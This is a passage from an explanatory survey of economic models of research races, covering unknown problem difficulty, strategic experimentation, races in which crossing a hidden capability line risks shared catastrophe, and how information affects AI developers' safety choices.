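When firms know that the prize is decades away, they race only slightly too hard. Each ignores the loss of its rival's stake, but under the joint plan that stake falls from 0.40 in the first row to 0.07 in the last, because a distant prize is worth little today.

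This reassurance depends on the size of the prize and on how heavily firms discount the future. If the prize in the last row were a hundred times larger, the excess would return to 241 percent. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the excess would be 32 percent rather than 9 percent. Firms that expect self-improving AI to bring a vast and lasting advantage may therefore race much too hard even when the threshold is far away.

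The two-stage example shows the same pattern as the table. Racers start at about twice the speed of the joint plan and, if they are level, finish at more than three times its speed. But in models where a small lead is decisive, competition is hardest at the beginning. Doraszelski describes the typical race in these models as a short, intense battle, after which the winner completes the project with little competitive pressure. In the model with delayed information, the early contest uses up, on average, the whole profit that the eventual winner could have made. Whether it makes sense to race hard when the finish is far away thus depends largely on whether a firm that falls behind could still catch up.

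Fudenberg and colleagues also find that rivals who are level run at full speed to the end once half the prize would cover the cost of the remaining distance. With a prize of 110 and a cost of 10 for each two-step period, half the prize pays for five periods, so the sprint begins no more than ten steps from the finish. With a larger prize, it begins further out. At greater distances, the firms vary their effort unpredictably until one of them falls behind and quits.

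In these models, the only harm from speed is wasted money. The joint plan is slower only because fast research is expensive, and the end of the race does the loser no harm beyond losing. A disaster that struck both firms, such as the one Fudenberg and Koh add, would give them another reason to slow down, which the figures above don't include.

The models also assume that firms know how hard the problem is. Firms do not know when the discovery will come, but they know exactly what chance of success each unit of effort brings, or how many stages remain. If they did not, they would learn about the difficulty from failure. In Song and Zhao's *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2018), firms that cannot tell whether the first stage is solvable eventually give up. AI developers do not know which row of the last table applies to them. A company that thought the discovery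 was months away when it was decades away would choose more than seven times the effort that a race at the true distance calls for.

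## Models of races in which no one knows how hard the problem is

Racers who know the hazard rate learn nothing from five years without a discovery, but racers who don't know it gain evidence about how hard the problem is. They may conclude that the goal is out of reach or that it must now be close, depending on their prior, the probabilities they held at the start.

### When success may be impossible

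Sometimes nobody knows whether a discovery is possible, as with the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Suppose a laboratory puts the chance at 60 percent, and the hazard rate is 0.5 a year if the discovery is possible and zero otherwise.

After two years the laboratory has found nothing. If the discovery is possible, the chance of two such years is e^(−0.5 × 2), or 0.37. If it is impossible, two such years were certain. Bayes' rule weights each possibility by how strongly it predicted what happened:

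belief after two years = (0.6 × 0.37) ÷ (0.6 × 0.37 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.36

The laboratory estimates its own hazard rate by multiplying this belief by 0.5, so its estimate has dropped from 0.30 a year to 0.18. The true rate is still either 0.5 or zero, but zero now looks more likely than before.

Laboratories grow pessimistic faster when they can see a rival's failures. If two laboratories work on the problem and see each other's results, they learn as much from two years of failure as one laboratory would learn alone in four, and their belief falls to 17 percent.

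### When the line must lie somewhere

A racer may be certain that the line lies somewhere on a scale of progress from 0 to 10 and think every point equally likely. If the racer reaches point x without crossing the line, it must lie in the remaining 10 − x units, so the hazard per unit of progress is 1 ÷ (10 − x). This is 0.1 at the start, 0.5 at 8 and 1 at 9. The further the racer gets without crossing the line, the more likely the next step is to cross it.

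With an exponential prior, the hazard stays constant, as in a memoryless race. With a heavy-tailed prior, which leaves a substantial chance that the line is very far away, the hazard falls. The table compares the three priors, using a heavy-tailed example in which the chance that the line lies beyond x is 5 ÷ (5 + x).

| Prior | Hazard at 0 | Hazard at 5 | Hazard at 8 | Hazard at 9 | Median distance left at 9 |
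|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely from 0 to 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| Exponential | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 5 |
| Heavy-tailed | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 14 |

All three priors give even odds that the line lies below 5, so racers who compared only their median estimates at the start would think they agreed. At 9, one racer is certain of crossing the line within the next unit of progress, while another puts the chance at 7 percent, though both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. Someone who gave the three priors equal weight at the start would see the hazard rise only from 0.15 to 0.22 at 9, because reaching 9 without crossing the line is also evidence against the prior that ends at 10.

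A rising hazard gives competitors a reason to speed up if crossing the threshold wins the race, but a reason to stop before the threshold if crossing it causes a disaster, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

A racer can also doubt that the threshold exists and still grow more worried about the next step. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) point out in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* that the chance of success on the next try can rise while the chance of ever succeeding falls. Someone might be 80 percent sure that a lost document is in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely to hold it. By the formula in Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes*, after seven empty drawers the chance that the document is in the desk has fallen from 80 percent to 33 percent. But because only one drawer is left, the chance that the next drawer holds it has risen from 10 percent to 33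 percent.

The self-improvement threshold may resemble the document. If the returns to research effort, r, are above 1, progress must begin to accelerate by the time AI does all the research, so the threshold lies somewhere on the way to full automation. If r is below 1, there may be no threshold. If no one knows r, each step of automation that passes without runaway progress would make runaway progress less likely overall, but more likely at the next step.

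In Burtsev's model, however, crossing the threshold is hard to notice at first, so developers can't search these drawers thoroughly. A year in which no one notices a crossing is therefore weaker evidence than these calculations assume, whether people find it reassuring or alarming.

### Effort in a fading race

*Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) models a race between firms that do not know the hazard rate. As time passes without success, the firms grow pessimistic, cut their research and may quit. At a given belief, each firm tends to work harder when it has more rivals. But the number of rivals also changes how fast belief falls, so firms in a more crowded race do not necessarily work harder throughout.

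In *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, Hussain shows that in a similar race, a firm's effort equals its belief that the discovery is possible, multiplied by the effort it would make if it were sure. The formulas imply that, at the same date and belief, each firm in a three-firm race works 20 percent harder than each firm in a two-firm race. The three together do 80 percent more research, so their belief falls 80 percent faster. Extra rivals can therefore raise each firm's effort early in the race and lower it later.

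In Hussain's model, firms never quit. Their effort settles at a low, steady level because staying in the race costs nothing beyond the research itself. Malueg and Tsutsui include a fixed running cost, which eventually drives pessimistic firms out. An AI company with thousands of staff and long leases on data centres has large fixed costs, but it may be able to cover them by selling its existing AI models.

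A researcher who keeps failing may still be right to continue. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) considers a researcher with many different projects, at most one of which can work. If the search is worth starting, it is worth continuing until it succeeds, even though it may never succeed. The desk example suggests why. If opening the first drawer was worth the trouble for a 10 percent chance of finding the document, opening the last one is worth it for a 33 percent chance, even though the document is probably elsewhere.

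### Waiting for others to experiment

When companies can all use one another's results, each has a reason to let the others pay for the experiments. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, isolate this motive by removing the winner-takes-all prize. Each player divides its resources between a safe project with a known return and a risky one that may never return anything. All players see every result, and the first success proves that the risky project is good.

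For example, suppose the safe project pays 1 a year. If the risky project is good, it pays an average of 2 a year, with successes arriving at a rate of 0.5 a year. With a discount rate of 5 percent, a player working alone should keep experimenting until its belief that the project is good falls to 8 percent. Ten players acting for their joint benefit should continue down to 1 percent, because a success would help all ten.

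Ten players who each act for themselves stop at 8 percent in the symmetric equilibrium, as one player would. They also learn too slowly, because each starts to hold back before that point, hoping the others will continue. Taking turns can bring total experimentation close to the best level, but the pace is still too slow.

*Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010) analyses an "encouragement effect" that works against this. If a single success does not settle the question, a pioneer may persist for longer because its success could bring the others back, and it would benefit from their later experiments. The effect is absent from the model of Keller and colleagues, where the pioneer learns everything it needs to know from its first success.

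When knowledge spreads freely and the winner keeps no special advantage, the danger is that competitors will put in too little effort. The frontier AI race only partly fits this description, because companies learn from one another's papers and former employees but also hope that an early lead will last.

### How a rival's breakthrough can restart a race

When firms know how hard a problem is, a rival's success is bad news for a firm still working on it, because the rival is now ahead. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) considers firms that don't know, for which a rival's success also suggests that the problem is easier than they feared. Choi sums up their reaction as "If you can do that, why not me?" A follower that would otherwise slow down or quit may therefore speed up.

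After two years of failure, the laboratory with the 60 percent prior puts its own hazard rate at 0.18 a year. If a rival then solves the same problem, the estimate rises to 0.5. After four years of failure, it would rise from 0.08 to 0.5. A rival's breakthrough therefore changes the laboratory's beliefs more when the laboratory has become more pessimistic. Choi also notes that a firm that has dropped out could return once a remaining rival makes an intermediate discovery.

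A firm that falls behind stays in the race only if the prize is large enough. Dosis and Muthoo (2019), in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, study two firms that must complete a research stage and then a development stage, without knowing whether the project is viable. The firms see each other's results and can stop and restart at will. If a period of full effort costs 1 and, when the project is viable, brings a 10 percent chance of success, their formulas imply that a firm one stage behind quits if the prize is below about 33 and works at full effort if it is above.

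That reaction affects how long the firms keep searching while neither has succeeded. The table shows the belief in the project's viability at which they stop.

| Prize | Belief at which racers stop | Belief at which a joint plan would stop |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 45 percent | 45 percent |
| 33 | 57 percent | 43 percent |
| 100 | 15 percent | 11 percent |
| 1,000 | 1.3 percent | 1.0 percent |

Raising the prize from 32 to 33 makes the firms give up sooner. At 33, the first firm to complete the first stage must keep competing with its rival, so completing that stage is worth less. With much larger prizes, the racers search almost as long as they should and stop only when they are nearly certain that the project is hopeless. Their main error is then duplicating work. Because Dosis and Muthoo ignore discounting, a joint plan would run one laboratory at a time, but optimistic racers run both at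 full effort, even after one of them has completed the first stage. Companies that expect a vast prize from self-improving AI would fall in the last row, where growing pessimism does little to slow the race.

Dosis and Muthoo give superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, as a real example. In 1986, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller announced a ceramic that superconducted at 35 degrees above absolute zero, which had seemed impossible. The following year, another team reported a material that worked at about 90 degrees above absolute zero. Hundreds of scientists then rushed into the field in search of fame and patents.

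A false breakthrough can start a rush too. In 1989, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Utah announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. According to Hussain, they went public before verifying their experiment because they had heard that an Italian team was close to the same discovery. Laboratories hurried to reproduce the result, but most failed, and only a small group of believers continued the research. An exaggerated claim of runaway self-improvement could start a similar rush, and rivals might take longer to disprove it if only one company had the evidence.

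### What silence and exit reveal

Rivals often cannot see each other's results. In *Competitive experimentation with private information*, Moscarini and Squintani (2010) study two firms that each have private evidence about how promising a project is and can see only whether the other is still in the race. A rival that stays in must have fairly good evidence, so its presence is encouraging, and some firms enter only because the other has.

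When one firm quits, the other can infer how weak the quitter's evidence was and becomes less optimistic. If it was already close to quitting, it quits immediately and regrets not having done so earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the "survivor's curse". It can lead firms with quite different costs to abandon a project at almost the same time, after spending longer on it than they would have if they had shared their evidence.

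The "fifth-generation" computer projects have been suggested as an example of several teams giving up on the same line of research. Japan, the United States, Britain and a European programme all pursued massively parallel machines in the mid-1980s. All four had given up by the early 1990s, when the few machines they had built failed commercially.

A firm can also make the opposite mistake and leave too early. If its evidence is discouraging, it may quit, then see its better-informed rival carry on and learn that it should have stayed. In an earlier version of the paper, Moscarini and Squintani (2007) found that these early exits make total research too low if society is impatient enough for the discovery.

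In this model, a firm quits only when it has lost hope of succeeding. An AI company might instead pause because it thought the threshold was close, and its rivals might not be able to tell whether it had paused for that reason or because it had lost hope.

Firms may also stay silent about their results to influence whether others keep trying. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025), players benefit from one another's experiments, so a player may hide its lack of success to keep the other experimenting. In Song and Zhao's race, where the winner takes the final prize, a firm may instead hide its success so that the other gives up.

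In Song and Zhao's model, firms do not know whether the first of two stages can be solved. A firm that solves it early announces the solution and collects a reward, although this lets its rival start on the second stage too. A firm that solves it later keeps quiet, because its rival is close to quitting and an announcement would keep the rival in the race. A firm that has found nothing after long enough quits.

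In one example, each firm initially thinks the first stage is 80 percent likely to be solvable. If it is, each firm succeeds at a rate of 1 a year. Research costs 0.8 a year, and the two stages pay 1 and 0.2. A firm announces a solution found before 0.10 years, hides one found between 0.10 and 0.29 years, and quits at 0.29 years if it has found none. A firm that quits still thinks the stage is 73 percent likely to be solvable, but it leaves partly because its rival may already have the answer.

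The two firms search for a total of 0.59 years before giving up, compared with 0.69 years for a single firm. The chance that anyone solves the first stage is therefore about 36 percent with two firms and 40 percent with one. If the research cost is 0.2 instead, two firms search slightly longer in total than one would. Competition thus makes firms give up too early when research is expensive relative to the prize, and slightly prolongs the search when research is cheap.

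### Pauses and second attempts

A race can also fade and restart without any breakthrough. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) studies a race in which experiments take time to produce results. Investors worry both that success is impossible and that an experiment already under way will succeed before theirs does.

Suppose the prior is still 60 percent and the hazard rate 0.5 a year, but each result arrives two years after the work that produced it. After two years of full investment, no results are in, so the estimated probability that the discovery is possible is still 60 percent. But a new investor can win only if the discovery is possible and none of the experiments under way succeeds, which has a probability of 22 percent. If everyone then stops for two years and nothing turns up, the estimated probability that the discovery is possible falls to 36 percent.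 No earlier experiment can now beat a newcomer, so the probability that a newcomer can win rises from 22 to 36 percent, and investment may resume even though everyone is more pessimistic about whether the discovery is possible.

With short delays, these breaks disappear and investment declines gradually. Large AI training runs take months, so a lull in the race could mean companies are waiting to see what their rivals' current runs produce.

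*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) gives another reason why abandoned research may revive. One of its examples is a computer scientist trying to build artificial general intelligence without knowing which model design to use or at what scale the ability might appear. When an approach fails, either it is wrong or the problem is hard and needs more time.

Suppose each approach has a 50 percent chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach succeeds at a rate of 1 a year if the problem is easy and 0.1 a year if it is hard. After a researcher has tried one approach for two years without success, the chance that it is valid falls to 32 percent. The researcher then spends two years on another approach, which also fails. The problem is now more likely to be hard, so the first approach's failure is weaker evidence against it, and the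 chance that it is valid rises to 36 percent.

In Wu's model, a single researcher works on a problem without knowing how hard it is, and the best plan alternates between new approaches and old ones. If the researcher knew how hard the problem was, returning to an abandoned approach would never be worthwhile. The model has no competing firms, but it shows how a method that everyone has given up on can become attractive again simply because the alternatives have failed.

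## Models in which crossing a hidden line brings disaster

In 2025 and 2026, several economists modelled AI races in which one racer can bring disaster on all of them.

### How far two firms go

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study the two-firm race mentioned earlier, in which advancing the technology risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The firms advance at the same steady speed. Each decides only when to stop, and cannot restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk of disaster depends only on the leader's technology level and disappears once both firms have stopped.

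This hazard is another way of describing a hidden line. If the hazard at level x is λ(x), the chance of reaching level T without a disaster is

chance of safety up to T = e^(−total hazard from 0 to T)

Suppose the line has a fixed but unknown position, and disaster strikes when the leader crosses it. The chance of reaching T safely is then the chance that the line lies beyond T. For any hazard curve, some set of beliefs about the line's position gives the same chance of reaching each level safely, so the firms face the same odds and make the same choices in both models. The two models are equivalent because a follower only covers ground that the leader has already crossed safely, and because a firm that isn't advancing can't cross the line.

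Consider a firm whose rival has just stopped. If it takes one more small step, its profits rise by some proportion from then on, but it may lose all of them. It should continue while

proportional gain in profit per unit of progress > hazard per unit of progress

and stop when the two are equal. The discount rate drops out, because the gain and the loss apply to the same stream of future profits.

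In one of their examples, each unit of progress expands a firm's market at a rate of 30 percent. The firm's share of the market depends on its lead. Two level firms get half each, and a firm one unit ahead gets 73 percent. When the firms are level, pulling ahead raises a firm's share at a rate of 50 percent, so the total gain is 0.8 per unit. The hazard is 0.2 at the start and grows at a rate of 40 percent per unit, so it reaches 0.8 at

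ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 0.4 = 3.47

Neither firm goes past 3.47 in any equilibrium. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and then have no reason to go on. Before that point, each firm is tempted by the market share it would gain if its rival stopped. Fudenberg and Koh compare this upper bound to the choice of a single firm that always believes, wrongly, that its rival is about to stop.

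The lower bound comes from the case of a firm whose rival never advances from the starting point. The advancing firm soon has most of the market, so it gains less from further progress and would stop at 1.91. In every equilibrium, the leader goes at least that far.

If the firms chose a common stopping point for their joint benefit, they would ignore market share, because one firm's gain is the other's loss. They would count only the 30 percent growth in the market and would stop at 1.01.

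| Stopping point | Level | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Joint plan | 1.01 | 22 percent |
| Lower bound | 1.91 | 44 percent |
| Upper bound | 3.47 | 78 percent |

The firms would not keep to the joint plan without enforcement. If one firm stopped at 1.01, the other would continue to 2.34 and take 79 percent of the market. In an equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, both firms go all the way to 3.47. If market share depended much more steeply on the lead, the firms could stop at different levels, both below the upper bound.

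A higher hazard shortens this race, and doubling it at every capability level lowers the upper bound from 3.47 to 1.73. But the firms stop only because the hazard rises with capability, and they would never stop if it stayed at 0.2.

### Late news and doubtful rivals

These bounds assume that each firm sees at once when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh then let the news arrive after a random delay. In their example, the danger is already so high that both firms would be better off stopping immediately. Each firm gets the equivalent of 10 years of current profit if they stop together, 1.18 years if both race forever, and 0.74 years if it stops while its rival races forever.

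If a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped, racing forever is an equilibrium, because a firm that stops first falls behind and stays in danger until its rival notices. Stopping together is also an equilibrium. With shorter delays, the firms stop in every equilibrium, but each would rather stop second, so they may race too far while each waits for the other. The distance they overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

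Distrust is more damaging. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, and fears that it will otherwise never stop. The table applies the formulas to three delays.

| Average delay | Stop now, as a rational rival would | Race until the rival's stop is visible | Stop first, and hope a rational rival follows | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
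| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.4 years | 1.51 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 1.18 |

If proof that a rival has stopped takes three years to arrive, two rational firms can both stop at once, because disaster would probably strike before a firm that kept racing got its proof. If the delay is only one year, racing on until the proof arrives becomes the better choice. Both firms then wait for proof, so neither stops. Neither is willing to stop first, because that is worth less to it than racing forever, so every equilibrium ends in disaster.

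With a delay of 0.4 years, waiting for proof is even more attractive, but stopping first now beats racing forever because a rational rival would quickly follow. One firm can therefore stop early and the other follow. In this example, faster detection rules out early stopping when the delay falls below about 2.3 years, but makes it possible again below about 0.6 years.

Even then, two rational firms might not stop racing. With the 0.4-year delay, the model shows only that the chance they race forever is at most 75 percent. If each firm thought the other was as likely to be rational as not, that limit would fall below 1 percent.

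Real firms can also restart after stopping, which the model rules out. Fudenberg and Koh note that the upper bound would no longer hold if the model allowed restarts. The threat of resuming the race could sustain an earlier stop, but it could also keep both firms racing past the bound.

### Deploying at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) presents a model in which more danger does not always restrain racers. Two rivals decide whether to deploy a powerful AI system. The first to deploy pays the cost and wins the prize if the system is safe. If it is unsafe, both suffer the same disaster.

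Suppose deployment costs 10, the system is 80 percent likely to be safe, and a disaster costs each rival 100. If the prize is worth V and the winner takes all of it, the expected payoffs are

first to deploy = 0.8V − 20 − 10

rival = −20

The expected loss from disaster, 20, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better than going second whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5. But the first to deploy expects to make money only if the prize is worth more than 37.5, and the two rivals together gain only if it is worth more than 62.5.

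Tan calls the range of prizes between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region". With a prize of 30, the first to deploy expects to lose 6, while its rival expects to lose 20. If each would lose 200 in a disaster, their expected losses would be 26 and 40, so going first would still be better by 14. The region would then run from 12.5 to 62.5. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a side that holds its fire can hope to avoid war, so it has more reason to wait if the war would be worse.

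In Tan's model, racers would not slow down merely because they learned that a full AI disaster would be worse than they thought, since the harm from the disaster cancels out. A limited disaster, which some people expect to serve as a warning shot, would therefore have to persuade them to slow down in some other way.

A warning could even speed up the race if each side trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a player thinks its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent. Going first then lowers its estimate of the chance of disaster by 10 points, which is worth another 10. That covers the cost of deployment, so the player would go first even if the prize were worthless. Doubling the harm from a disaster doubles this incentive.

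These results depend on the assumption that if one player holds back, the other will deploy. If both held back, each would get zero, which is better than losing 6, so holding back could also be an equilibrium if each expected the other to do it. Tan notes that in a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, cooperation is stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan thinks that model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way each side expects the other to keep accelerating.

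A warning shot might therefore work by changing what racers expect of one another. It might also show them that their systems are less safe than they thought, and that change does not cancel out of their calculations. If the chance of safety fell from 80 to 40 percent for both players, the prize needed to make going first worthwhile would double from 12.5 to 25. But both would still be willing to deploy at a heavy expected loss, because the first to deploy would now need a prize of 175 to break even.

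Tan also considers a warning that leads governments to change the payoffs. In the example, they could make the deployer liable for an additional 200 if its system proved unsafe, or guarantee the loser 40 percent of the prize. Either change would raise the deployment threshold to 62.5, the level that is best for the two players together. Tan concedes that no company could post collateral for twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller liability would still raise the threshold.

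### The prize and the shared danger

Gan asks how much of the excess danger comes from the prize and how much from each company neglecting the harm to the others. In the illustrative 18-month scenario described earlier, three racing companies face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set their pace for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6 percent.

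Another month of delay gives safety research more time, but a company accepts it only if the danger falls by enough. Under the common rule, the month must reduce the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points to make up for the delay in profits. A company acting alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so it requires three times the reduction, 0.75 points. The prize raises the required reduction by another 7.5 points, because a company that waits while its rivals don't is less likely to win.

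| What drives the companies | Share of chips used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The prize and neglect of the harm to others | 50 percent | 75 percent |
| The prize only | 3.1 percent | 33 percent |
| Neglect of the harm to others only | 0.33 percent | 12 percent |
| Neither, as under the common rule | 0.06 percent | 6 percent |

If a policy first removed the prize for speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent, closing 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If it first made each company count all the harm from its own research, removing the prize afterwards would close only 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two motives multiply each other. A company that counts a third of the harm is in effect three times as responsive to the prize. Averaged over both orders, removing the prize closes 65 percent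 of the gap.

Gan chose how strongly the prize rewards an early arrival so that the racing companies would devote half their chips to research. That split is therefore not a measurement of the real race. The calculation shows how strong the reward must be to explain such a fast race, but not whether the real reward is that strong.

One company slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule. If one company adopted the slow pace, the other two would reduce their research from 50 to 35 percent of their chips, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57 percent. Requiring more safety work also has a limited effect if companies can still choose their speed. Raising every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its chips would lower the chance of catastrophe only to 54 percent, because the companies would offset part of the added safety by racing faster.

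Gan finds that if the companies published all their capability research immediately, they would slow to the pace set by a common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its own research added. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research secret, which would bring back part of the race.

### Danger by the month and danger by the step

A hidden line endangers racers only while they are advancing capability. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) also counts the danger from systems already in use. Gan calls this danger "state hazard", and it builds up each month. The danger from advancing is "step hazard", which depends only on how far capability advances.

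Suppose an advance brings a total step hazard of 0.10, while the systems in use bring a state hazard of 0.01 a month. If the advance takes 10 months, the total hazard is 0.20, or an 18 percent chance of catastrophe. If it takes 20 months, the total is 0.30, or a 26 percent chance, so slowing down has increased the risk. But if safety research during those 20 months halves both hazards, the total falls to 0.15 and the chance to 14 percent.

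In Gan's scenario, reducing capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of a company's chips lengthens the dangerous period from 18 to 30 months. If safety research achieved nothing, the longer period would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. With the productivity Gan assumes, each month of safety research at the usual level removes about 8 percent of all later hazard. Pausing for a year at the start and moving the research chips to safety work would then reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent.

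A pause can also reduce danger without any safety research. The company keeps acquiring chips while it waits, so it later passes through the most dangerous levels more quickly. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points for this reason alone, while a pause that begins after about month 13 raises the chance. The benefit would shrink or disappear if rushing made each step more dangerous.

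Fudenberg and Koh also consider a race between two firms in which the hazard continues after both have stopped. Stopping then saves a firm only from the further increase in danger, so a high but constant hazard gives it no reason to stop. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level prolongs the race, because it leaves firms with less future to protect. In their market-share example with a 10 percent discount rate, the gain from pulling ahead would always outweigh the added danger while the firms were tied, and the upper bound of 3.47 would disappear.

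### When racers do not know the danger

Racers in these models do not know whether or when disaster will strike, but they know the odds, which AI developers do not. In *Racing to Ruin*, for example, both firms know the hazard at every level, and each knows that the other knows it.

Suppose the two firms in the market-share example think the true hazard is equally likely to be the original one or a tenth of it at every level. Applying the stopping condition to their average estimate raises the upper bound from 3.47 to 9.2, the same as if they knew the lower hazard was correct. The further they get without a disaster, the more confident they become in the lower hazard. But if the higher one is correct, their shared uncertainty can lead them past the point where they would otherwise have stopped, and disaster will almost certainly strike before they reach 9.2.

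Disagreement creates another problem. Suppose one firm is sure of the original hazard, the other is sure of the lower one, and neither changes its mind. If the worried firm stops at 3.47, the confident one continues to about 7. The worried firm estimates a more than 99 percent chance of disaster before the confident firm stops, so it sees that firm as much like a rival that never stops.

The worried firm then has little reason to stop. The danger depends only on the leader's level, so keeping up with a rival that would continue anyway adds no danger, and it brings in more profit until the disaster happens. But keeping up gives the confident firm a reason to go beyond 7, since it now has market share to win. The pace depends on the firm with the lowest estimate of the danger, which may also be the most mistaken firm.

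In Tan's model, disagreement about whose system is safer has a similar effect, because each player can believe that its own rushing benefits everyone. The model does not cover cases in which players disagree about how bad a disaster would be, or in which they would suffer different losses from it.

The level of danger also affects which remedy looks best. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75 to 25 percent, the share of the gap between racing and the common rule that the prize explains, averaged over both orders, falls from 65 to 44 percent. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, impatience and neglect of the harm to others would be enough to explain the assumed speed without any prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though not for a race at full speed. A company that believes those figures and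 one that believes 75 percent could disagree about both how dangerous the race is and what drives it.

They could also disagree about whether slowing down helps at all, because nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan considers a regulator who wants to cap the monthly hazard without delaying any advance by more than a year. In the scenario, the final system would be 57 times too dangerous without safety research. If that research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both limits. If it is at least 69 percent as productive, a company could meet them by spending a year on safety research alone and then developing at the original pace while keeping most of its chips on safety research. Between those figures, Gan's results do not show whether any rule would work.

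## Models of what better information does to a race

Better measurement could show an AI developer where its rivals stand, or how far all of them are from the self-improvement threshold. Most models of information in races consider only information about rivals. The two kinds of information overlap, because a rival's success can show that a problem is solvable, as in the race that Song and Zhao model.

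### What teams know about one another

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 1 − e if a rival's does, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The winner is usually the most capable team if µ is large and the one that took the fewest precautions if µ is small.

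Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But if the team would have won anyway, it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

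se ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n

This gives s = µ/(en), with a maximum of 1.

A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take fewer precautions. If every team's capability is public, the outcome depends on the gap, Δ, between the best two. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, the most safety it can maintain without tempting the second team to undercut it. Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the chance of disaster, where k = en − e + 1.

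| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, small µ | Chance of disaster, large µ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en | 0 |
| Its own capability | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k), if µ < k | kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), if µ < e | the same, plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

For two teams, the formulas give these results.

| Setting | Know nothing | Know their own capability | Know both capabilities |
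|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1.5, e = 1 | 25 percent | 50 percent | 52 percent |
| µ = 3, e = 1 | 0 | 15 percent | 30 percent |
| µ = 1.5, e = 0.5 | 0 | 33 percent | 30 percent |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know whether they are weak or strong. A team that doesn't know has to choose one safety level for both cases, and if it is strong, it would be cutting corners needlessly. A team that knows it is weak no longer has that reason to hold back, so it cuts corners.

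Whether secrecy is safer than openness depends on the setting. When capabilities are private, a disaster is likely only if the winner is weak, which requires every team to be weak. When they are public, a close second-place team is enough to make a disaster likely. As µ grows, the chance that all n teams are weak shrinks much faster than the chance that the best two are close, so secrecy becomes safer. In the last row, where teams mind losing less, openness is slightly safer.

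Someone acting alone can ignore unwelcome information, so on average it can't hurt them, but it can hurt racers because it also changes what their rivals do. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) credits this point to the economist Thomas Schelling and gives an example in which staying silent doesn't prevent the harm. An AI adviser can see whether a defender is strong or weak. If the defender is strong, the adviser gains by proving it, since the attacker then stays away. Silence therefore suggests weakness, and on average the defender does worse than it would with no adviser. A promise to always stay silent would solve the problem, but the adviser would have a reason to break it whenever the defender was strong.

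Armstrong and colleagues model a no-information case in which teams do not know even their own capability. They argue that AI developers are close to this position, because developers know what money and talent they have but not how hard AI is or which route leads to it. This is therefore the model's closest case to a race towards an unknown threshold. But the model cannot show what would happen if the teams learned how far away the threshold is, because only the differences between their scores matter. If AI turned out to be harder for every team by the same amount, neither the ranking nor the temptation to cut corners would change.

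### Far apart or neck and neck

In that model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two countries. If one country's capability minus its safety is k and the other's is K, the first country wins with probability

e^(mk) ÷ (e^(mk) + e^(mK))

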